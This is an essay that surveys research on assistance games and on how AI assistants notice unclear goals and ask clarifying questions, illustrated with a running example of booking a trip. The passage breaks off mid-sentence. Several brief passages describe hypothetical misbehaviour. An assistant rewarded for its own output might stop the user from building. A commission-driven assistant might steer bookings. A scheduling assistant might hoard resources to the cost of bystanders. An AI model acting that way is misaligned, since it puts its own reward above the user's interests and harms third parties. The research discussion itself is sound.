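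Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A woman makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and each staple 0.48. If she chose as though she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that she hardly cares which she gets and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes herself but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

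*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) studied this kind of exchange, in which the person acts partly to teach and the robot interprets her actions as meant to teach. The best strategies usually take too long to work out during a conversation, but Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of games in which the best strategies can be found quickly.

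In their example, two blocks stand one on top of the other, and a person and a robot will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. She goes first. Their robot reasons as follows:

1. It imagines a person who ignores robots. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, either position will do.
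2. It imagines a *literal* robot that learns from this person. A block on top makes the literal robot certain of the tall shape, but a block at the side leaves it in doubt.
3. It imagines a second person, who knows how the literal robot reasons. If she wants the tall shape, she puts her block on top, where nobody can misunderstand it.
4. It treats the real person as the second one. A block at the side must therefore mean the wide shape.

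If the literal robot's starting probability for the wide shape, *b*, is below a third, a person who wants that shape can do nothing to get it. Putting a block at the side raises the probability to at most 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*). Starting from 0.25, it reaches only 0.4, so the robot still bets on the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the result is also the tall shape. The robot that reasons in four steps gives her the shape she wants whatever its starting probability, as long as she is close to perfectly rational.

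The method works in one round only if each goal has its own action and taking that action requires no effort from the user. Requests for a place to stay often come close to this. Adding "with a desk" takes three words, and an assistant can reasonably assume the user added them for a reason.

If the person isn't trying to signal, the other robot can be right less often than the literal one. Say *b* is 0.25 and people who want the tall shape put their block on top only half the time. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right for the 75 per cent of people who want it. The other robot is right for everyone who wants the wide shape but only half of those who want the tall one, or 62.5 per cent of people in all. Lazarski and Fisac argue that their robot is still preferable because people have more control over it. That seems right when the same person will use the robot again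 and can learn how it responds. The benefit is less clear for a stranger booking one trip, who may have mentioned a desk because the last listing she looked at had one.

### Arranging for the goal to show

An assistant can also create the situation in which the person's next action will reveal the most about their goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call this a *critical decision point*. They compare what people with different goals would do next, add up the differences across every pair of goals, and count the situation as critical if the total is above a threshold.

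In a cooking test of this idea, a person knows which of 30 meals she is making, and a robot that doesn't know takes turns with her. If the meal could be a salad or a stew, the robot fetches ingredients that both require. Once everything is on the counter, she has to put the kale either in the bowl or in the pan, and the robot learns which meal it is. The robot looks up to four steps ahead and chooses moves that would be useful for many meals and would also make her next action reveal more about which one she is making.

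In simulation, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The method added 0.70 steps, while a robot that always sought the most information added 7.02, and one that updated its probabilities without trying to influence the person added 11.0. The information-seeking robot fetched things like onions that gave it information about the meal but were no use for making it. Seeking information was worthwhile only if it took few enough extra steps. The researchers also tried two meals with a real robot arm. Their method added one step and three steps, and its rivals added between seven and ten. One of the researchers played the human cook, so this test shows little more than that the arm could do the task.

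The robot had all 30 recipes in advance, and the simulated cook never changed her mind. The method also doesn't need the person's consent. Ghose and colleagues used it in a game of hide-and-seek to help a robot catch a person who was trying not to be found.

For the user in March, the earlier choice between a cottage with a good desk and one with a hot tub is a decision point of this kind. If we use the same figures for how people with each purpose would click, showing her both cottages and waiting for her click before booking is worth about 0.93. That is twice what the unreliable answer was worth, and she may find it less tiresome than a question.

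### From three purposes to 10⁴⁰⁰

With three purposes and three places, anyone can check the sums by hand. For years researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a player builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant can move around and place or break blocks. Both gain a point for a correct block and lose a point for an incorrect one.

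PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build little or nothing because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the player will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

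| Simulated player | Actions without help | Actions with AssistanceZero | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates recorded players | 200 | 158 | 27% |
| Imitates them and also plans ahead | 245 | 179 | 26% |

An assistant that learned to copy a human expert, much as a chatbot does in its first stage of training, built only 3 per cent of the house and saved the second player about four actions.

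Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for an experienced human player. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it broke the rest of that row itself. It also started with jobs that hardly depended on the plan, such as digging out the foundations once the player had marked the outline.

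The players had a finished plan in front of them, so their goals were completely clear, and the assistant couldn't ask them questions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar game where the actions are messages. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the task got done. They argue that the usual training discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single replies that people rate highly. In a longer game, a question could make up later for any reward it loses at first. They haven't yet tried this training.

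They did try rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, which made the assistant trained with PPO slightly more useful. They warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might learn to keep the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself. An assistant that earned a commission on each booking would have a similar incentive to discourage the user from staying in her friend's spare room.

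### How well any assistant can learn to play

AssistanceZero works well in one game but has no guarantee for others. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a guarantee in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In their setup, a person and an assistant meet for *T* rounds. In each round, the person has some preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds, and both receive the same reward. They have no common language at first, so they have to work out over time what each action means.

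The researchers measure *assistance regret*, the gap between what the pair earned and what they would have earned with the best fixed code, chosen in hindsight. That code is hard to find because there are so many possible codes. With ten preferences and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion.

They therefore compare the pair with about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible total. Their algorithms keep the shortfall from this target to roughly *T* to the power ¾ after *T* rounds. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, that is 1,000 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and the shortfall per round keeps shrinking with more rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand how to turn sequences of the person's actions into strategies for the assistant, the shortfall falls to roughly the square root of *T*, or 0.01 per round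 after 10,000 rounds.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63 per cent in every such game, unless RP and NP, two classes of problem that computer scientists believe are different, turn out to be the same. This limit applies to the worst case, so a particular user and assistant may do much better, and those who already share a language start with a large advantage.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that a real user might not meet. She has to follow a learning algorithm herself, and the assistant has to see how well each round went. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. The researchers show that without this last condition, there are fundamental limits on what the pair can learn. A user with an unformed goal violates this condition if the assistant shows her a picture of a cottage and it makes her want to write.

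### When she is still finding out what she likes

Assistance games assume that the person knows θ. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, dropped that assumption. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates, and the problem is to find the best machine without wasting too many goes on the others. In the assistive version:

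1. The person says which machine she wants to try, based on the payouts so far.
2. The assistant chooses a machine, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees the payout. The assistant never does, and can only learn from what she asks for next.

This also describes a user learning about her own tastes, if the machines are places to stay and the payouts are how much she enjoyed each one. The payouts measure satisfaction rather than fulfilment because they come only after she has tried something.

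If she already knew which place she liked best and made only occasional slips, the assistant could book whatever she asked for most often. Chan and colleagues proved that this policy would lead to a limited number of mistakes, however long the two continued. If she is still learning what she likes, the same policy can fail permanently. Suppose her first cottage stay happens to be bad and her first hotel stay is fine. She then asks for the hotel, the assistant keeps booking it because that is her usual request, and neither of them ever tries a cottage again.

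The researchers simulated people who learned in different ways, with four machines and 50 goes. The table gives the change in total reward when the assistant joined in:

| How the person chooses | Assistant knows how she learns | Assistant assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes whatever has paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches at random after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
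| Picks each machine as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly perfect strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed the person already knew what she wanted usually left her worse off than if she had no assistant. Even an assistant that made the right assumption didn't help the nearly perfect learner. The researchers attributed this to the assistant's imperfect training.

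The second row is the most surprising. Someone who switches after every loss gambles poorly because she keeps leaving good machines after a single loss. But she stays with a machine whenever it pays out and leaves whenever it doesn't, so the assistant can work out every payout from her choices and do the learning for her. With its help, she fell short of the best machine by 3.5 points in total, almost matching the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. More generally, people whose choices revealed more about the best machine did better with assistance. An assistant may therefore work better with a user who complains after every bad night than with one who weighs up the evidence in private.

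In a variant where the assistant decided each time whether to let the person choose, it learned to have her try everything, then watch what she picked, then stick with that. This makes sense for films or lunches, but a user who takes one holiday a year would need 50 years to complete 50 rounds. She would also be unlikely to welcome an assistant booking a place she hadn't asked for. It could instead suggest one, or remind her that her dislike of cottages is based on one wet weekend.

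The simulated people all had fixed tastes that they had yet to discover. They resemble someone who doesn't know whether she sleeps better by the sea, but not someone whose goal hasn't formed yet.

### Keeping her options open

If the assistant can't tell what she wants, perhaps it should make her better able to get whatever it turns out to be. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built assistants on this principle using *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens to her:

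empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; final state)

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much an observer can learn from her actions about where she ends up, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Using base 2, eight reachable states give an empowerment of 3. Opening a door to a ninth raises it to 3.17, while a second door into a room she can already enter adds nothing.

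In one of their tests, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where she was going:

| Assistant | How often she reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
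| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference usually failed when the assistant put a block on the square the user was trying to reach. She then stood beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so they remained stuck. The empowering assistant took longer but always cleared a way out. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two, using empowerment when the list of possible goals is long or doubtful.

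*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment over a long enough period guarantees her at least a certain reward, averaged over all the goals she might have. This does not guarantee a good result for the particular trip she has in mind.

Giving the user more options can also be a mistake. In the table of places, the cottage without internet was worth 10 to a user who wanted to rest, and the one with internet only 7. In the second cottage she can do everything she can do in the first and also read her work email, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would always choose it. The small bags of Doritos in the pantry had the same purpose as the missing internet. People sometimes want help closing off an option, and a measure that counts options will count that help as harm.

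The other failure affects people the assistant isn't working for. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe a scheduling assistant that keeps a manager's week flexible by reserving scarce meeting rooms, which leaves her colleagues with nowhere to meet. They measure the harm by comparing a bystander's empowerment under this assistant with his empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They also prove that the bystander ends up with less control than before if the assistant regularly chooses actions that help its user but harm him, and he loses more from those actions than he gains from everything else it does.

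In simulations, Yang and colleagues generated many small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of them, depending on its objective and abilities. Changing the objective made a large difference even on the same grids, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm.

The bystanders in these grids followed fixed rules, whereas real colleagues would respond by complaining or by getting assistants of their own. More assistants might make things worse. If the user's assistant holds a cottage, a flat and a hotel room until she makes up her mind, it keeps her options open and she loses little. But if every visitor's assistant does the same for a busy weekend in March, most of the rooms in town will be reserved for people who won't use them, and she may not find one near her friend.

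## Do today's assistants notice an unclear goal and ask about it well?

The calculations about when to ask assumed an assistant that already knew what it was unsure of. A real assistant has to notice that the user left out the purpose of her trip, ask about that rather than about breakfast, and then use her answer when booking. It can do any one of these and fail at the others. If it notices a gap but asks whether she prefers the sea or the hills, her honest answer may not help it choose. If she says "I need to write" and it books a cottage without a desk, it has wasted her time by asking.

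In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals while respecting their right to make their own decisions. OpenAI's guidance is closer to a procedure, while Anthropic's leaves more to the model's judgement. Under either policy, an assistant should consider what the March trip is for, but the policies aren't evidence of what the models do.

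### Noticing that something is missing

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 tasks in a web browser. Of these, 38 required finding information and 36 required taking an action, such as booking a stay or sending an email. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, played 44 users of different ages, incomes and levels of expertise, who put the tasks in their own words and sometimes left out a requirement from the original instruction. The model being tested saw only the conversation, but could ask up to five questions.

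On the information tasks, most models hardly ever asked. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, asked something in 23.0 per cent of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. None of the other seven reached 5 per cent. These figures include requests that left nothing out, so even a perfect assistant wouldn't ask in every run.

These rates are more revealing when compared with those for the original, complete instructions, where Astra asked in 21.1 per cent of runs and Opus in 7.9 per cent. An assistant that is good at noticing gaps should ask much more often when instructions are incomplete, but Astra's rate barely changed.

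The difference was larger on the action tasks. Astra asked in 53.5 per cent of runs with the reworded requests and 25.0 per cent with the complete ones, and Opus asked in 49.3 and 27.8 per cent respectively. But some simulated users had asked to review things before the model sent them. Across all nine models, agents asked in 78 per cent of those runs, mostly to confirm, and in only 16 per cent of runs where the user just told them to act. Checking before spending someone's money is good practice, but an agent that checks because the user told it to hasn't shown that it noticed an unclear goal.

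Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, looked at *deep research agents*, which search the web at length and write reports with citations. They took questions from three existing collections and made them vaguer. They removed the scope (such as a place or a period), swapped technical terms for general ones, dropped the user's preferences about the answer, or did all of these at once. They then sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked the user something, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no awareness of a problem. On one collection, the vaguest versions of the questions produced these results:

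| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |

When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7 per cent of cases.

The reports got much worse at meeting the original need. Tongyi-DR's average score on this collection fell from 0.84 to 0.33. But the citations in the other two agents' reports supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader would have had little warning that the reports were missing the need. In one example, the full question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

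Some of this is unfair to the agents. DR Tulu can't hold a conversation of several turns, so asking a question would have meant not answering. The question about the drug also makes sense without any mention of tonsils, so nothing in its wording shows that a detail is missing. The low score measures how far the report is from answering a question the agent never saw.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude shortened tasks that were different from the original but not incomplete. For example, shortening "find all users between 18 and 34" to "find all users" produces a different task. They ran agents on each shortened task and discarded it if the agents reliably completed some new, sensible task instead.

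Like the question about the drug, "a place to stay for a few days in March" looks complete enough that a booking site would accept it. To notice that the purpose is missing, an assistant has to know that people take such trips for different reasons. Assistants may be more likely to overlook a missing detail when the user refers to it vaguely than when the user leaves it out. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase like "the file" could lead agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the detail sometimes made them realise they needed it.

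How often a model such as GPT or Claude asks for clarification depends partly on the product built around it. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computing tasks in each of four *harnesses*, the programs that pass a model its instructions and carry out its actions. When instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked for clarification in 26.6 per cent of runs on average. In the other three harnesses, the same models asked in between 8.5 and 10.7 per cent of runs.

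### Asking about the thing that matters

The nine models in *PersonaCUABench* asked 609 questions. Only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about something the user had already said and 23 per cent had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the questions about things already said were presumably confirmations, which a cautious user may welcome. Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15 per cent of them were about a requirement the user had left out, compared with 42 per cent of the 65 questions DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked.

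Requiring the assistant to ask questions did not improve its score in one test. Li and colleagues reran Astra with a rule that it had to ask the user at least one question before acting. It asked 2.4 questions per task and took about nine more steps, but its average score on the reworded requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be chance.

Showing Astra a profile of the user, with details such as age, education and spending habits, didn't recover the loss either. Astra gave older users shorter answers, which met fewer of their requirements. A profile may suggest how someone likes to read, but it doesn't contain what they forgot to mention in their request.

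*LHAW* better shows what good questions can achieve. Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks that agents could otherwise do, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows results for 100 tasks that involve choosing and using software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Questions per attempt | Success without asking | Success with asking |
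|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7 | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.8 | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7 | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5 | 44% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.5 for the same gain of 32 points, which suggests it asked too much. But on a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts and its success rose from 69 to 91 per cent, while Sonnet asked in 11 per cent and gained nothing. Sonnet had less to gain, since it started at 79 per cent. Asking often can therefore waste a user's time on one kind of work and help on another. This pattern is more useful than the ranking of the five models, since all of them have since had successors.

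The questions also had faults unrelated to their number. Another language model reviewed them and most often flagged them for asking several things at once. Among attempts that included questions, it flagged 38 per cent of GPT-5.2's for asking too much and 31 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's for asking too little.

Agents can ask fewer questions when questions are more of a burden on the user, at least if someone tells them about the user's situation. Pu and colleagues added a note about this to Sonnet's instructions. When the note described a user who was waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and the answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points. When the note described a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It also asked more about details that mattered. The average ranged from 0.99 questions per attempt when the detail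 was essential and the user was waiting, to 0.22 when Sonnet could work out the detail itself and the user was busy.

The missing details in these tasks were mostly things like a file name or a threshold. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, studied a problem closer to that of the tourist who wanted to walk through the city centre but didn't say so. They built 500 planning puzzles in which a person has several goals but tells the agent only some of them, because she misunderstands the situation. The agent sees her stated goals, her beliefs about the situation, the true situation and the plan she expects it to follow. It has to work out which results of that plan she wants. In the March example, the agent would see the itinerary she has in mind (train, lunch with the friend, cottage) and have to decide whether lunch is a goal or just something on the way.

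When the prompt simply asked for the person's goals, none of the models asked a question first. This proves little, since the prompt had asked them for an answer. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models with nearly complete results, named 75 per cent of the hidden goals in puzzles about planetary rovers, but it found the exact set in only 56 per cent of those puzzles. In puzzles about satellites, it named 55 per cent of the hidden goals and found the exact set 15 per cent of the time. Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to ask questions, which were answered by another model that knew the goals. This helped a great deal in some kinds of puzzle but not in all.

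### Using the answer

Even a well-aimed question may not help. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents that asked about a requirement the user had left out then met it in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks. When the instruction included the same requirements from the start, agents met them 61 per cent of the time. On action tasks, agents met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases after asking.

Most of the problems in that study arose after the user had spoken. Agents did worse on the reworded request than on the original in 1,230 cases. In 60 per cent of these, the agent acted on what the user said but got some of it wrong. In just 17 per cent, it lost points solely over things the user never mentioned. Asking more questions doesn't fix mistakes about what the user has already said. One simulated user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak,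 with bacon or sausage. This met three of the four formal requirements, but the user gave it two out of five.

*AM-BENCH* shows how much depends on what is missing. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of their 48 tasks. One was complete. In the others, the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or a constraint on what the agent was allowed to do was either ambiguous or absent. Every model tried every version three times in every harness, making 20,160 runs. Agents could ask for clarification but never got a reply, so the researchers estimated what a reply would have been worth:

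estimated success = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *F* is how often the same model and harness succeeded on the complete version of the task. *F* replaces a run's result only if the agent asked. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs.

| What was absent | Success without a reply | Estimated success with replies |
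|---|---|---|
| The goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A constraint | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The large gain for goals suggests that agents often noticed when they had no idea what to produce. If the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty, a gain of 24 points means they asked in roughly a third of the runs where the goal was missing. By the same reasoning, they asked in about 4 per cent of the runs where a constraint was missing.

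The last row is the most worrying. Agents finished the work in 77.5 per cent of these runs, slightly more than with complete instructions, but every time they finished, they had broken a rule nobody had told them about. It seems harsh to blame them for that, but if the user's visit to her friend is meant to be a surprise, an assistant that emails the friend to ask which dates would suit will spoil it. Because the request gives no hint of a rule, an assistant could avoid this only by always checking before certain actions, such as writing to other people.

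The estimates are probably too optimistic, because they assume that the user's reply supplies everything missing and that the agent then performs as well as if it had known everything from the start. The 10 cases out of 33 in *PersonaCUABench* suggest otherwise. In *LHAW*, where agents did get replies, Opus 4.5's score rose from 47 to 78 per cent, short of the 100 per cent it had scored on the complete tasks. That 100 per cent overstates Opus's ability, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks it had already solved at least once.

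### Training an assistant to ask when it pays

Developers could train an assistant to ask questions that reveal a lot about the user. But a question can be informative and useless. If every free cottage in March is inland, finding out that she loves the sea tells the assistant something true about her and changes nothing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, propose rewarding a question only for how much it improves the result. They define its value as

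*g* = *Q* − *V*

where *Q* is the average result if the agent asks the question and then carries on, and *V* is the average result if it just carries on. This resembles the value of information from the booking example, with one important difference. That calculation assumed an assistant that makes perfect use of the answer. Here *g* measures what the answer is worth to this particular agent, so a question whose answer it would ignore is worth nothing.

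Training replays the same moment several times. Suppose the simulated user wants to write. As in the earlier ratings, the cottage with internet is worth 8 to her and the one without, 0.

1. The agent carries on without help, twice. It books one cottage and then the other, scoring 8 and 0, so *V* is 4.
2. From the same moment, it asks what the trip is for and then books. It scores 8 both times, so *Q* is 8 and the question is worth 4.
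3. It also tries asking whether she prefers the sea or the hills, and scores 8 and 0. That question is worth nothing.
4. A small separate model, the *controller*, learns to predict these values from the conversation alone, without knowing what the user wants.
5. The agent learns from the same attempts. Each attempt that began with a question gets credit for beating the average of 4, which makes the agent more likely to ask that question and to use the answer as it did then.
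6. The process starts again with the improved agent, because the value of a question changes as the agent gets better at guessing or at using answers.

The controller also chooses which questions to try during training, so promising ones come up more often than the agent would ask them by itself. To keep this from distorting what the agent learns, the method weights each result by the chance that the agent would have asked the question divided by the chance that training included it. If those chances are 10 and 50 per cent, the weight is 0.2. Training also tries a second question, chosen without the controller, in case the controller underrates it.

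After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is above zero. It repeats this choice after each question. When no remaining question has a predicted value above zero, the agent proceeds with the task.

Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared it with 13 other methods in ten settings with simulated users. It had the highest average in all ten, though by very different margins:

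| Setting | Before training | Best other method | *CLEAT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing travel options to suit a user | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Judging whether an instruction is incomplete | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Answering questions with details missing | 38.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The first two gains are substantial. The last two are smaller than the variation between repetitions of the experiment, so they may be due to chance. The second row comes closest to directly measuring whether the model notices that instructions are incomplete, since it gets credit for asking when they are and for going ahead when they aren't.

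The agent kept much of what it learned. When the researchers removed the controller after training, the agent still scored 59.5 per cent on travel. When they used the controller to favour informative questions instead of valuable ones, the agent did worse in two customer-service settings than it did with no guidance. The agent has a limited number of turns, so each informative question may leave one fewer for doing the work.

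The results also show that an assistant can be right without having understood the request. On the questions with details missing, the trained model gave the correct answer 48.4 per cent of the time but cleared up every missing point only 34.9 per cent of the time. So in at least 13.5 per cent of cases, it was right with something still unresolved. The missing detail may not have mattered to the answer, or the model may have guessed well. Repeating a task helps to tell these apart, because a lucky guess is less likely to succeed every time. In *AM-BENCH*, one of DeepSeek's models succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9 per cent of the incomplete tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 11.0 per cent. Agents are somewhat erratic even with full instructions, so not all of that gap comes from guessing at the goal.

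*CLEAT* has limits that matter for real users. It picks questions from a prepared list, and it counts the user's time against a question only if the test it trains on does. If the test doesn't, the controller will ask any question that seems likely to help even slightly. Training also requires replaying the same moment with the same hidden goal, which is easy with a simulated user but impossible with a person, who remembers being asked.

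### What simulated users can show

Four of these six studies used simulated users, which let researchers put the same request to nine models and see at which step each one fails. Doing this with people would be slow and expensive. Results from simulated users are much less certain evidence of how well assistants serve real people.

A simulated user always has the answer, because the researchers have given it the complete instruction. The one in *LHAW* answered only questions about the details that Pu and colleagues had removed, and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgement. These tests therefore cover users who know what they want but haven't said it, and leave out users who are still making up their minds or who quit because they are tired of questions.

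Simulated users also make things up. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78 per cent of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9 per cent contradicted it. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent didn't ask and it passed. Such answers make asking look worse than it would with a user who knew which year they needed. They also help to explain why forcing Astra to ask lowered its success on complete action tasks from 58 to 47 per cent. Real users also add requests partway through a conversation, but they don't usually contradict their original goal.

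Other distortions make assistants look better. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customers in a well-known test with 451 people. The simulated customers had been wordier, more polite and more complete in their first message than the people were. If simulated users generally differ from real ones in this way, real users leave more for an assistant to notice than these experiments suggest.

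Simulated users' ratings are also unreliable. One simulated user, a retiree on a modest income, asked for a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. Two agents prepared the offer and stopped, as asked, but the simulated user gave one five out of five and the other two out of five. When two human annotators rated a sample of the same results, each matched the simulated user's score exactly only about 37 per cent of the time, but came within a point of it nearly 80 per cent of the time.

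There is little evidence from real use. The best comes from Wen and colleagues, who collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and the public version of DR Tulu. The researchers asked about their own work, read the report, and rewrote the question if the report wasn't what they wanted. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question included something the first lacked. The first question most often lacked scope (45 per cent), followed by technical terms (37 per cent) and preferences (33 per cent), and in about a fifth of the pairs it lacked more than one of these.

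The pairs come from only three people, and only from conversations where the first report disappointed them, so we can't use the logs to estimate how often people leave things out. But in these conversations, real users discovered what they had left out by reading a long answer to the wrong question. A question at the start might have prevented this, or they might not have realized they needed to state the scope until they saw the report. To find out, someone would have to give one group of real users an assistant that asks and another group one that doesn't, then count how often each group has to start again.

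## Can an assistant help someone form a goal without choosing it for them?

Someone who rewrites a question after reading a disappointing report may have already known what she wanted and forgotten to say it. But if a user hasn't formed a goal yet and an assistant asks her "What is the trip for?", she has no true answer to give and may make one up.

Contrasting places may help her more than questions, but the assistant picks the places, so it also influences what she ends up wanting.

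### Making up one's mind by choosing

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build their preferences while someone is asking about them. Some of the evidence came from offering people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first bet, but many of the same people price the second higher when asked to put a price on each. If they were reporting values they already had, choosing and pricing would rank the bets in the same order. Similarly, the user might choose a cottage over a flat but offer to pay more for the flat.

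Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec went further in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is effectively random. They then stated the most they would pay for it. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet the prices made sense in relation to one another. Nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

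The size of this effect is in doubt, since Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure with everyday goods in 2012 and found only very weak effects. But the pattern is a warning to anyone designing an assistant. If the first cottage the user sees costs £200 a night, £120 may seem cheap for the rest of the search. Her later answers may all be consistent with each other, but that wouldn't show that she had the preference before the conversation began.

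### A simulated user who recognises what she wants

In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to help people whose goals are unformed. In their example, someone wants a personal essay with "a unique tone" but can't say what kind. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant. She realises only after seeing both that she wants an essay that reveals a lot but stays restrained.

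To train an assistant for such people, the researchers built a simulated user with a hierarchy of intents, running from vague to specific. A story might need to include an animal, more specifically a pet, and more specifically still a cat. A language model made each hierarchy by listing the features of an existing story, article or drawing and then making them gradually more general. On average, a piece had about 27 intents. The conversation then works like this:

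1. The simulated user starts with a few of the broadest intents and can ask only for those.
2. If the assistant's reply shows or specifically mentions an intent one level below one she already has, she recognises it and can ask for it from then on.
3. A near miss adds 0.25 to a score. When the score passes a threshold, set at random for each intent, the intent becomes *emerging*, which means that she can hint at it. More near misses can turn it into a discovered intent.
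4. The assistant earns one point for every newly discovered intent and loses up to one point if its reply is too long.

Suppose the user knows that she wants to be near water, and would recognise "by the sea" if it came up. Asking "What kind of water?" achieves nothing, but suggesting a cottage on a beach reveals her intent at once. A lake cabin and a riverside flat are near misses that together score 0.5. If the threshold is 0.4, that is enough for her to say, "Maybe somewhere more open?"

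For most of the training, the reward was:

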